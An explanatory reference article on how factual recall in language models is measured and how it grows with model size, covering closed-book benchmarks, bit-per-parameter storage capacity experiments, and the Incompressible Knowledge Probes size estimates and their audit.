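# How factual recall in language models grows with scale, and how much of AI progress scale explains

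## What factual recall is and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most can complete "the capital of Mongolia is" with "Ulaanbaatar" because training stored the fact in their internal numbers, mixed in with grammar, arithmetic and everything else they can do. Factual recall means stating a specific fact correctly from those numbers alone, without a search tool, database or document. Larger models recall more facts than smaller ones, and the increase is regular enough that researchers have fitted formulas to it. This makes recall useful for studying how much of the progress in AI comes from building larger models, which is a broader and more disputed question.

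### Training and scale

A model's parameters, or weights, are the internal numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs to produce an output. The parameter count, written N, is how many a model has. The downloadable models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

A language model processes text as tokens, short chunks that are often whole common words and sometimes fragments of rare ones. During pre-training, the first training stage, the model is given a very large body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more likely. The model learns facts because they reduce its prediction error, although nothing in the procedure singles them out. For example, a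 model that gives "Ulaanbaatar" a high probability after "The capital of Mongolia is" does better than one that spreads the probability over every city in Asia.

The pre-training loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. An average loss of 3.0 therefore corresponds to a typical p of about 5%.

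Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons at length and declines some requests. It includes reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Post-training affects measurements of factual recall because it changes how readily a model answers when it is likely to be wrong.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10²² operations. "Scale" can mean parameter count, amount of data or compute. The three usually grow together, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

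A scaling law is an empirical formula that links scale to loss. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early examples in 2020. Where data is plentiful, their law for parameter count has the form

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here L is the loss, N_c is a constant and α is an exponent that they put at about 0.076. A tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters has a loss of 3.0. The formula then gives about 2.5 at 1 billion parameters and 2.1 at 10 billion, and the typical probability of the right token climbs from 5% to 8% to 12%. Each tenfold step removes the same fraction of the loss that remains, so the absolute improvements shrink while the cost of each step grows. (Later versions add a term for the amount of data and a floor below which the loss cannot fall, since no reader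 could predict text perfectly.)

Loss is an average over every token in the text, including punctuation. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Scaling* that scaling laws give only coarse predictions of overall performance and do not show which facts a model retains. Finding that out requires testing the model on individual facts.

### What counts as a fact

Li defines a fact as a triple of entity, attribute and value, such as (Apple, headquarters, Cupertino). Nobody should be able to derive the value from other facts or from regularities in language, so Li drops questions about the systematic names of chemical elements, which follow from a naming rule. This condition never holds perfectly. Someone who has never heard of a university can still guess that it was founded between 1500 and 2025, but knowing which of those roughly 500 years is right requires having stored the fact.

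A question that needs several facts can test reasoning as well as recall. One question in *SimpleQA Verified*, a test set by Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), is about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. A model must recall two birth dates and subtract. A wrong answer could come from an error in either step, so a clean test of recall includes few such questions. In this set, 3.7% of the questions require reasoning and 7.3% require more than one step.

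Recognizing a correct answer is easier than recalling it. In a multiple-choice test the right answer is already on the page, and blind guessing scores 25% with four options or 10% with ten. Many well-known tests of AI "knowledge" take this form. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, lists both four-option and ten-option tests among its evaluations in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Scores on such tests partly reflect stored knowledge, but a model can also find the right answer by eliminating implausible options.

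Letting a model look up answers affects its score even more. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools answer their questions almost perfectly, while the best model without tools scored 55%. Nearly all the difficulty is in recalling the answer from the weights, so a score obtained with web search is not evidence about recall.

### Closed-book testing

The standard way to measure factual recall is closed-book question answering, in which a tester asks the model a short question, supplies no documents, and compares the output with a reference answer. The wording can affect the result, since a model may correctly complete "Apple's head office is based in" but fail on another phrasing. To account for this, Jiang and colleagues wrote 20 versions of the question for each of 15 relations and applied them to 12,671 subject-relation-object triples.

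For years, researchers usually took their questions from TriviaQA, a collection of about 95,000 trivia questions that Mandar Joshi and colleagues released in 2017. It was built for reading comprehension, with documents attached, and other researchers removed the documents to test recall. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, called TriviaQA saturated, meaning that leading models scored too high on it to distinguish between them. Their replacement, OpenAI's SimpleQA, has 4,326 questions.

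A recall question can be ambiguous, or its answer can go out of date. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has two good answers, a city and a law firm, so SimpleQA's question writers had to specify which kind of place they meant. SimpleQA also excludes questions whose answers might change, so a question about a television character's partner names the season. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a similar rule for its recall test, where every fact is either static or explicitly dated. The test also requires Wikipedia to support each answer, which is sensible because a wrong answer is weak evidence about a model's memory if the fact was not in its training data.

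Despite these precautions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the items were faulty, after giving 1,000 finished questions to a fresh annotator and examining the disagreements. Haas and colleagues, at Google, found that the set also contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, apparently because the question writers had found a topic that easily produced questions and kept using it. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates, rebalanced the topics, reconciled conflicting sources and gave numerical answers an acceptable range. They also dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages. The remaining 1,000 questions make up SimpleQA Verified.

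Both sets consist of questions chosen to be difficult. OpenAI kept a SimpleQA question only if at least one of four answers from its own models was wrong, and the Google team removed questions that all the leading models got right. A score of 50% on either set therefore does not mean that a model can recall half of all facts. The scores are useful for comparing models on the same questions, and larger models clearly score higher. In the first SimpleQA results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 8.6%. On SimpleQA Verified, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro, in ascending order of size, scored 10.2%, 27.8% and 55.3%. Google does not publish their parameter counts, so these scores show that recall improves with size but not at what rate.

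### Guesses, refusals and leaks

Graders mark each SimpleQA answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so comparing models requires deciding how to treat questions they decline to answer. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the SimpleQA Verified questions and answered 19.2% of the whole set correctly. But its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 54.1%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.9%.

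SimpleQA's headline number is a compromise, the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among attempted ones. With n questions, c correct answers and i incorrect ones, it works out as

$$F = \frac{2c}{n + c + i}$$

One more attempt with a probability q of success adds an average of 2q to the numerator of the F-score (F) and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F whenever q exceeds F/2. A model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess that has more than a 20% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score rewards guessing and suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead.

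Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, took up that suggestion for Artificial Analysis. Their benchmark had 6,000 questions at its launch in November 2025, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. The Omniscience Index is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so guessing pays only when the chance of success is above one half. The benchmark also reports accuracy, which is the plain percentage correct, and a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model failed to get right, the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. The three are connected:

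$$\text{Index} = \text{accuracy} - \text{hallucination rate} \times (100\% - \text{accuracy})$$

At launch, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, which puts its index at about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%.

Scores have since risen considerably. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 67.2% accuracy and Claude Fable 5 at 65.4%. Fable 5.1 was also more likely to give a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, and the two models' index scores were level. In October the company switched to a 3,000-question version, having removed questions that had become too easy. On the leaderboard for this version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, with a hallucination rate of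 11%. Under the index formula, those last two figures imply an accuracy of roughly 59% for Gemini. It therefore recalls noticeably less than Fable 5.1 and leads the index because it usually declines to answer when it lacks the right answer. Accuracy is the more useful measure for studying recall, though it too credits lucky guesses, and it counts every refusal as a failure.

Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in June that Fable 5 could pass safety-flagged questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that this happened in about 8% of tasks across its full test suite, mostly on scientific questions. A published score for Fable 5 can therefore reflect what both models recall.

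Once a test's questions and answers are on the public web, they may enter the pre-training text of later models, whose scores would then reflect memory of the test itself. OpenAI published SimpleQA in full, while Jackson and colleagues released only a tenth of their questions so that scores on the public and private questions could be compared. So far, models have not done better on the public questions, as they would be expected to if leakage had helped them. Across 86 models in October 2026, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of 0.2 points between index scores on the two sets, with scores on the private questions slightly higher.

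### Early history

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Fabio Petroni and colleagues treated language models as stores of facts. They turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and ranked the words that a model proposed for the gap. Their best model was the larger version of Google's BERT, which had about 340 million parameters and no training in answering questions. It ranked the right word first for about 32% of facts taken from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, but for only about 10% of a second set about people's places and dates of birth and places of death. The method could only test facts whose answer was a single token, but it showed that models learn retrievable facts from ordinary text prediction.

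A year later, Adam Roberts, Colin Raffel and Noam Shazeer tested how recall changes with model size in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* They trained four sizes of Google's T5 model further on question-and-answer pairs and tested each one closed-book. On TriviaQA the scores were about 29% at 220 million parameters, 36% at 770 million, 43% at 3 billion and 50% at 11 billion. Each step multiplied the parameter count by roughly three and a half to four and added about seven points. This growth is log-linear, meaning that multiplying the size by the same factor adds the same number of points. The gain depended heavily on the questions, though. On Natural Questions, a set drawn from real Google searches, the same fiftyfold increase in size raised the score only from about 26% to 33%.

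Roberts and colleagues also gave the 11-billion-parameter model extra pre-training in which it had to fill in missing names and dates. Its TriviaQA score rose from about 50% to 60%, a larger gain than they got by going from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters.

Those early results raise two questions that the rest of this reference takes up. The first is how recall grows with scale, including what shape the curve has, what determines its slope, and whether it holds for models thousands of times larger than the smallest T5. The second is what that growth implies about gains in capability generally, including whether new abilities appear gradually or suddenly, and how much of the improvement comes from scale and how much from better methods, data and later training.

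## How many facts a network of a given size can store

To measure how much a network can store, researchers generate a data set of invented facts whose information content they can calculate, train new models on nothing else, and work out how much of that information ended up in the weights. Recall tests on models trained on web-sized data sets do not show this, because nobody has a full list of the facts in the data or of how often each one appears. In the experiments with invented facts, storage capacity grows in proportion to parameter count, and the best-known estimate is 2 bits per parameter.

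### Counting facts in bits

One bit picks out one of two equally likely possibilities, and log₂ V bits pick out one of V. Storing a birth city drawn at random from a list of 200 therefore takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits. Storing a passport number takes far more, although each counts as one fact.

A counting argument sets a limit on capacity. Suppose a computer stores each of a network's N parameters in b bits. The network then has at most 2^(bN) different settings. Now take K questions with V possible answers each. There are V^K possible answer keys, and a type of network that can learn any of them needs at least one setting for each. Taking logarithms gives

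$$bN \ge K \log_2 V$$

as a short proof in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) sets out. The right-hand side is the number of facts times the bits in each, so the parameter count must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts. This holds only if the answers are random. If they followed a rule, the network could store the rule instead.

A network with 16-bit parameters can store at most 16 bits of facts per parameter. The argument does not show how close training gets to that limit, or whether large networks get as close as small ones.

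### The invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people. A program drew each name from 160 million possible ones and then drew the person's attributes independently at random:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
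| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |

That comes to about 47.6 bits per person. Each biography also gives a city of work, but this adds no information because it follows from the employer. The program then wrote a six-sentence paragraph about each person, choosing each sentence from 50 templates and shuffling the order, so the same facts could appear a thousand times in training with hardly any paragraph repeated.

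Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from random starting weights on these paragraphs alone. Most were lightly modernized versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. In the main experiment, each person's facts appeared 1,000 times during each model's training.

The next step was to turn the models' predictions into a number of stored bits. Counting correct answers would miss partial knowledge. A model that has narrowed a birth date down to two candidates holds 15 of the 16 bits, yet it gets half of such questions wrong. The method therefore uses the probability that the model gives to the true value. A probability of 1/2 leaves one bit missing, while a blind guess, at 1 in 67,200, leaves all 16 missing. For n people, the total is

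$$\text{stored bits} = n\log_2\frac{N_0}{e^{\ell_1}} + n\log_2\frac{S_0}{e^{\ell_2}}$$

Here N₀ is the number of possible names and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the model's average errors on a person's name and attributes, summed over only the tokens that state them and not the stock phrases in between.

With perfect recall, ℓ₂ is zero and the second term comes to the full 47.6 bits per person. The loss on names cannot reach zero, because the people appear in random order. At best, a model gives each of the n names a probability of 1/n, which leaves log₂(N₀/n) bits per name. For 1 million people that is 7.3 bits each. Adding the 47.6 bits per person brings the whole data set to about 55 million bits.

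Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, small terms aside, the weights must contain at least as many bits as this formula gives. Their argument is based on compressing the data set into a message for someone who has the trained model. The better the model predicts the data, the shorter the message can be. But no method can shrink random data overall, so the weights must contain whatever information the message leaves out. The proof averages over many random data sets because a programmer could write any single one into the network's code instead of its weights.

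### Two bits per parameter

The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter at every data set size, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned almost everything when the data held no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so about 30 million parameters are enough for the 55-million-bit data set. Depth and width made little difference as long as a model had at least two layers. Capacity stayed at or above 2 bits per parameter when Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the biographies with random identity codes and varied the codes' length, number and alphabet.

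The models could use these facts to answer questions. After further training on questions about half of the people, they answered questions about the other half nearly as well as they completed the original sentences. Only models at the limit of their capacity did noticeably worse, by a factor of about 1.2.

The growth is linear because the counting argument gives a limit proportional to N, and training fills about the same fraction of that limit at every size tested. The argument doesn't require that fraction to stay constant; this is an experimental result. Work from the 1960s to the 1980s also arrived at the figure of 2, finding that the simplest networks, with a single layer, can store up to 2 bits per parameter.

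Larger models also do more computation, which could in principle explain their higher capacity. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tests this by repeating the biography experiment with models that pass their input through the same layers four times, which adds computation but no parameters. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so capacity depended on parameter count, not computation.

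A model with 7 billion parameters, for example, could hold about 14 billion bits. That is enough for roughly 870 million birth dates at 16 bits each, or about 290 million full sets of attributes. Real birth dates often take fewer bits because other stored facts narrow them down. For instance, if the model has stored that someone was a member of the Beatles, that fact already places the birth in the 1940s. Once the decade is known, a date takes about 11.7 bits, so the same model could hold about 1.2 billion such dates.

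Allen-Zhu and Li say they believe that 14 billion bits exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. They put the two at up to 20.5 billion words, so their claim assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. They did not measure this, so the claim is much less secure than the 2-bit result.

### What changes the figure

Reaching 2 bits per parameter takes about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter, which would reduce the 7-billion-parameter model's capacity to roughly 440 million birth dates. Each time a fact appears in training counts as one exposure, so a single pass through a large web crawl could expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times.

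The design of the network had little effect on how many facts it could store after 1,000 exposures to each one. The LLaMA and Mistral designs, which many downloadable models use, matched GPT-2 except at very small sizes. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral. Allen-Zhu and Li traced this gap to the "gated" form of one type of layer, which is harder to train. The design therefore mostly affected how quickly a model learned facts.

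Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, usually after training, so that the model needs less memory. Going from 16 to 8 bits (int8) barely reduced capacity, but going to 4 bits (int4) cut it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. An int8 model therefore stores 2 bits of facts in every 8 bits of memory (25%), while an int4 model stores about 0.7 bits in every 4 (about 18%), so int4 stores fewer facts even in the same amount of memory.

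Allen-Zhu and Li used only one method of quantization and suggested that building low precision into training might work better. *Linger and Lose* (2026) tests that idea at 4 bits and below. Capacity still fell short, and the shortfall appeared late in training, when the models had many facts to store.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and routes each token to only a few of them. With 32 experts per layer, Allen-Zhu and Li's version used 8.8% of its parameters on any one token. Its capacity dropped by a factor of only 1.3 after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 after 100, whereas it would have dropped by a factor of about 11 if capacity depended on the parameters used for each token.

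*Mixture of Parrots* (2024) reports a similar result for memorizing phone books. Mixture-of-experts models matched dense models with the same total parameter count, and one with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model ten times that size. Total parameter count is therefore a better predictor of how many facts a mixture-of-experts model can store than active parameter count, which determines how much computation the model does per token.

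### Estimates from random text

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. A trained model can compress the sequences it has memorized, and the number of bits saved measures how much it has stored. As the data set grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

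The plateau rose in proportion to parameter count, as in the biography experiments. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision doubled the bits in each parameter but raised average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

The two papers measure capacity differently. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attribute values, which leaves out any capacity that a model uses for the wording of sentences. Their models must also connect a name to a fact across many phrasings. Morris and colleagues count every token, and their models have no language to learn because they only need to continue an exact sequence. These differences plausibly explain why the second figure is higher, but neither paper isolates their effects.

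Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to two-layer networks that had to memorize one random label for each short input. They found a much lower figure, about 0.785 bits per parameter, but total capacity again grew linearly with N. The linear growth is therefore much more robust than any particular number of bits per parameter.

### Memorizing real facts

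Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used real facts in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*. Most came from a commercial table of 10 million companies, which listed details such as each company's founding date, legal representative and longitude. Their models had between 20 million and 500 million parameters. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn and still answer about 95% of them exactly.

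Capacity grew linearly here too. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters, leaving out the embedding table that represents the vocabulary, correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. More training followed a curve of diminishing returns:

$$C = C^* - \alpha e^{-\beta E}$$

where C is capacity after E passes through the facts, C* is the level it approaches, and α and β are constants. Capacity levelled off near 1,000 passes. Below about 35 passes, the models could hardly memorize any set of facts to the required accuracy.

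Lu and colleagues then trained models on facts from Wikidata and extended the fitted line to the whole database. They estimated that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters and 100 training passes to store all of Wikidata's roughly 15 billion triples, and concluded that storing all public facts in a model's weights is close to implausible.

Lu and colleagues' trillion-parameter figure for Wikidata and Allen-Zhu and Li's claim about Wikipedia and textbooks cover different bodies of knowledge, so they don't necessarily conflict. Wikidata has more triples than the total number of bits in Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, and its count includes labels and references as well as facts. The trillion-parameter figure is also an extrapolation to a model more than 3,000 times the size of the largest one tested. It implies about 67 parameters per triple. At 1 bit per parameter, the result for invented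 biographies seen 100 times in training, 67 parameters could store more than a whole biography. Lu and colleagues' models therefore either stored facts much less efficiently or stored much larger facts.

The same experiments show that models are poor at sharing storage between related facts. Learning a fact in both directions, from company to representative and back, took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. Learning the difference between two companies' longitudes took no less capacity when the model was also learning both longitudes. Models did share storage between correlated attributes, such as a company's legal type and the code for that type.

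New facts could also overwrite old ones. A model trained only on book authors recalled 76% of them, but recalled none after further training on company longitudes.

### The smallest transformer for a set of facts

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, report a result that at first seems to contradict linear growth. A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all large language models, and its width, d, is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Basareh and colleagues gave one-layer transformers random triples and searched for the smallest width at which a network could learn every one. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the width needed rose only from about 3 to 19. For n facts, the best fit was

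$$d = 2.756 \ln(n + 80.6) - 10.09$$

Capacity therefore grows exponentially with width. If the parameter count depended on width alone, a slightly larger network could store vastly more facts.

The embedding table gives every item in the vocabulary its own row of d numbers. Each entity in this experiment was a separate item, so adding entities added rows. At 49,920 facts, the table held 316,000 parameters, 99% of the total, and the rest of the network had about 4,600. With both counted, the network stored 2.18 bits per parameter, and the ratio was between 2.04 and 2.19 for every data set of 1,560 facts or more.

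With E entities and three facts about each, an entity adds 3 log₂ E bits of information and one row of d parameters. Both log₂ E and d grow logarithmically with E, so the number of bits per parameter barely changes.

Basareh and colleagues ran a second experiment to check that the large table was not producing this result. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, adding types of relation to make up the difference. The table shrank, but the rest of the network had to grow, with the width needed rising from 6 to 45. With 96 entities, about three-quarters of the parameters were outside the table. Their figures still imply between about 1.8 and 2.2 bits per parameter in every case, counting all parameters. The logarithmic law describes width, while capacity remains close to linear in total parameters.

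The training was also much more thorough than in earlier work, with up to 40,000 exposures per fact and an extensive search for the best settings. The ratio still ended up near 2, which is good evidence that Allen-Zhu and Li's figure was not the result of stopping training too early, though these networks were tiny.

Basareh and colleagues also cite a theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorize n facts with a number of parameters that grows only as about √n. The counting argument implies that each parameter would then need more bits of precision as n grew, but ordinary training uses a fixed 16 or 32 bits.

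### Where the facts sit

A transformer alternates between two main types of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories. Leaving out minor terms, such a layer computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

where x represents the text so far at one position. Each key kᵢ is a pattern that the layer compares with x. The function f turns the match into a strength, and the layer adds the corresponding value vᵢ to its output in that proportion. A key might match text asking for the capital of Mongolia, for example, with a value that makes "Ulaanbaatar" more likely as the next word. In practice a single fact usually involves many keys.

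Attention layers can store facts when a model has no feed-forward layers. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward layers, models still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, though after 100 exposures they stored over 1.5 times less than models with those layers. The experiment doesn't show that attention layers store many facts in an ordinary model, which has both kinds of layer.

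Allen-Zhu and Li also mention, without giving detailed results, that removing the last layer of a nearly full model erased far more than that layer's share of the facts. This suggests that several layers store a fact together.

### From invented facts to real text

Some checks suggest that the results hold for more realistic text. When Allen-Zhu and Li had another language model write 40 varied biographies of each person, capacity stayed close to 2 bits per parameter. The effect of quantization also appears with real text. *Bits and Memories* (2026) measures how often models reproduce passages from their training data word for word. Storing the weights in 8 bits had almost no effect, but at 4 bits a model with 410 million parameters lost nearly three-quarters of its memorized passages. Its general ability to predict text fell less, by a little under half.

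Real text also differs from the experiments in ways that affect how many facts a model can store. Real attributes often follow patterns, unlike the invented ones, which are independent, and these patterns reduce the bits that each fact needs. For example, Lu and colleagues' models could sometimes give the longitude of a company they had never seen, because its name contained the name of a region. But real text also repeats facts in forms that models tend to store separately, and a general-purpose model has to learn language and reasoning as well. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on facts together with either of two language tasks, it memorized fewer facts than when it learned the facts alone.

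Real models also train on far more data than they can memorize. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly 0.05% of the size of that text. In their own experiments on web text, models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they memorized less of each passage and learned more of the patterns that passages share. Real models are well past that point, and how much of their capacity goes to facts depends on the training data. Many real facts get far fewer than 100 exposures, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that a large share of useless random facts in the training text can sharply reduce the storage of useful ones.

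The figure of 2 bits per parameter is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on what large models can store than as an estimate of how much they actually store. Even the limit is an extrapolation, since the largest downloadable models have thousands of times more parameters than any in the biography experiments.

Capacity also does not translate directly into test scores. Allen-Zhu and Li point to two LLaMA models, one with ten times as many parameters as the other, that scored 63.6% and 48.9% on a test of world knowledge. The larger model's score was only 1.3 times as high, but it may have stored more than 1.3 times as many facts, because a test covers a particular set of facts and many of the additional ones may not be on it.

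## How recall rises with size across real models

Storage capacity grew in proportion to parameter count in the experiments with invented facts. Researchers measure how recall grows in real models by asking models of different sizes the same questions. The broadest such comparison is *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which Li released in April 2026 and has since heavily revised. Each tenfold increase in parameter count adds about 16 percentage points to a model's score on the paper's questions.

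### How the test works

The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. To assign the tiers, Li tried each candidate question on six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question went into the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, or into tier 7 if every landmark failed. Li discarded the roughly 15% of candidates that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, since this pattern usually points to an ambiguous question or a grading error.

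| Tier | Landmark model | Parameters | Example of a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | Year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | about 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine |
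| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
| 7 | none | – | Country where Tadekho Hill is located |

The tiers are based on which questions the landmark models could answer, so they don't always match what people would call obscure. The Battle of Hastings is in tier 3 because a model with 7.6 billion parameters got its date wrong.

GPT-5 wrote most of the questions in the two easiest tiers. It produced mainly easy questions even when Li asked for hard ones, so the questions in the three hardest tiers come entirely from Wikidata and computer scientists' publication records. For full credit on a question about a scientist, a model must name the person's field and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. Naming only the field earns half credit, because a model could have guessed it.

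Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the answers. In the current version, a correct answer scores one and a wrong answer or refusal scores zero. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores, so every tier counts equally.

### The fit to parameter count

Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. They come from 19 developers and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With the score A in percent and N in billions of parameters, the line is

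$$A = 15.9\,\log_{10} N + 24.2$$

The line gives 24% at 1 billion parameters, 40% at 10 billion, 56% at 100 billion and 72% at 1 trillion. Each doubling adds 15.9 × log₁₀ 2, or about 4.8 points. Going from 500 billion to 1 trillion therefore adds as much as going from 1 billion to 2 billion, but takes 500 times as many additional parameters. The line can't continue forever, since it would reach 100% at about 58 trillion parameters.

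The line accounts for 91% of the variance in these models' scores (R² = 0.91). That figure is somewhat inflated, because Li left out models that refused to answer unusually often or that post-training seemed to have damaged. In another analysis in the same paper, of 100 open-weight models with known release dates, size alone gives an R² of about 0.82 and a slope of 14.9 points.

Individual models can score well above or below the line. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 75%, compared with 63% on the line. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, scored 49%, compared with 57% on the line.

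Models from different companies differ in much besides size, including their training text, but recall also rises with size within single families. In Li's results, Google's Gemma 3 models scored 20% at 1 billion parameters, 33% at 4 billion, 40% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion, a rise of about 18 points per tenfold increase in size. Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models went from 24% at 1 billion to 52% at 70 billion, or 15 or 16 points per tenfold increase. The overall slope therefore doesn't come from larger models happening to be made by companies with better data.

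### Estimating the size of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models. Li's main purpose was to estimate them by running the line backwards:

$$\hat{N} = 10^{(A - 24.2)/15.9}$$

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters. Each doubling in size adds only 4.8 points, so an error of five points in the score roughly doubles or halves the estimate. Li tested the method on open models, whose sizes are known, by removing each one in turn, refitting the line and estimating the removed model's size from its score. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size.

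In the first version of the paper, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread widely online. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan then reran Li's published code and reported the results in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026).

The most important problem was in the scoring. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could get a negative score on a hard tier. According to the paper, negative tier scores were kept, but the code replaced them with zero. This helped small models most, because they guess wrongly more often. Models below 1 billion parameters averaged about 0.05 with the floor at zero and −0.39 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Models above 500 billion parameters moved much less, from 0.57 to 0.51. The floor therefore flattened the line, so it reached GPT-5.5's score at a much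 larger model size.

Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions, about 9% of the total, as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about scientists used a name that at least two well-cited researchers share. One geography question was which country Cape Simpson is in. The only accepted answer was Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

Removing the floor and the flagged questions lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan took this sixfold drop as evidence that the method was too sensitive to choices that nobody had justified, and did not present the new figure as the model's true size.

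Li accepted the criticism and explained that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed the work before its release. Li also recalculated the estimates with other reasonable choices of penalty, floor and open models, and got sizes for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li had originally picked the settings that fitted the open models best. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

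The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier score can be negative and the floor makes no difference. Li also removed 89 ambiguous questions, leaving 1,311, and added a 90% range for each estimate. The table gives the estimates in trillions of parameters, with the ranges in brackets.

| Model | First version | Audit | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 (3.2–29.0) | 1.5 (0.3–8.3) | 4.7 (1.5–15.1) |
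| GPT-5 | 4.1 (1.4–12.3) | 1.3 (0.2–7.6) | 2.0 (0.6–6.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 (1.3–12.1) | 1.1 (0.2–6.5) | 0.7 (0.2–2.4) |

The revised range for GPT-5.5 runs from roughly the auditors' estimate to well above Li's original one. Removing ambiguous questions did little to narrow this range. R² rose only from 0.900 to 0.910, and the estimates for leading models changed by less than 5%.

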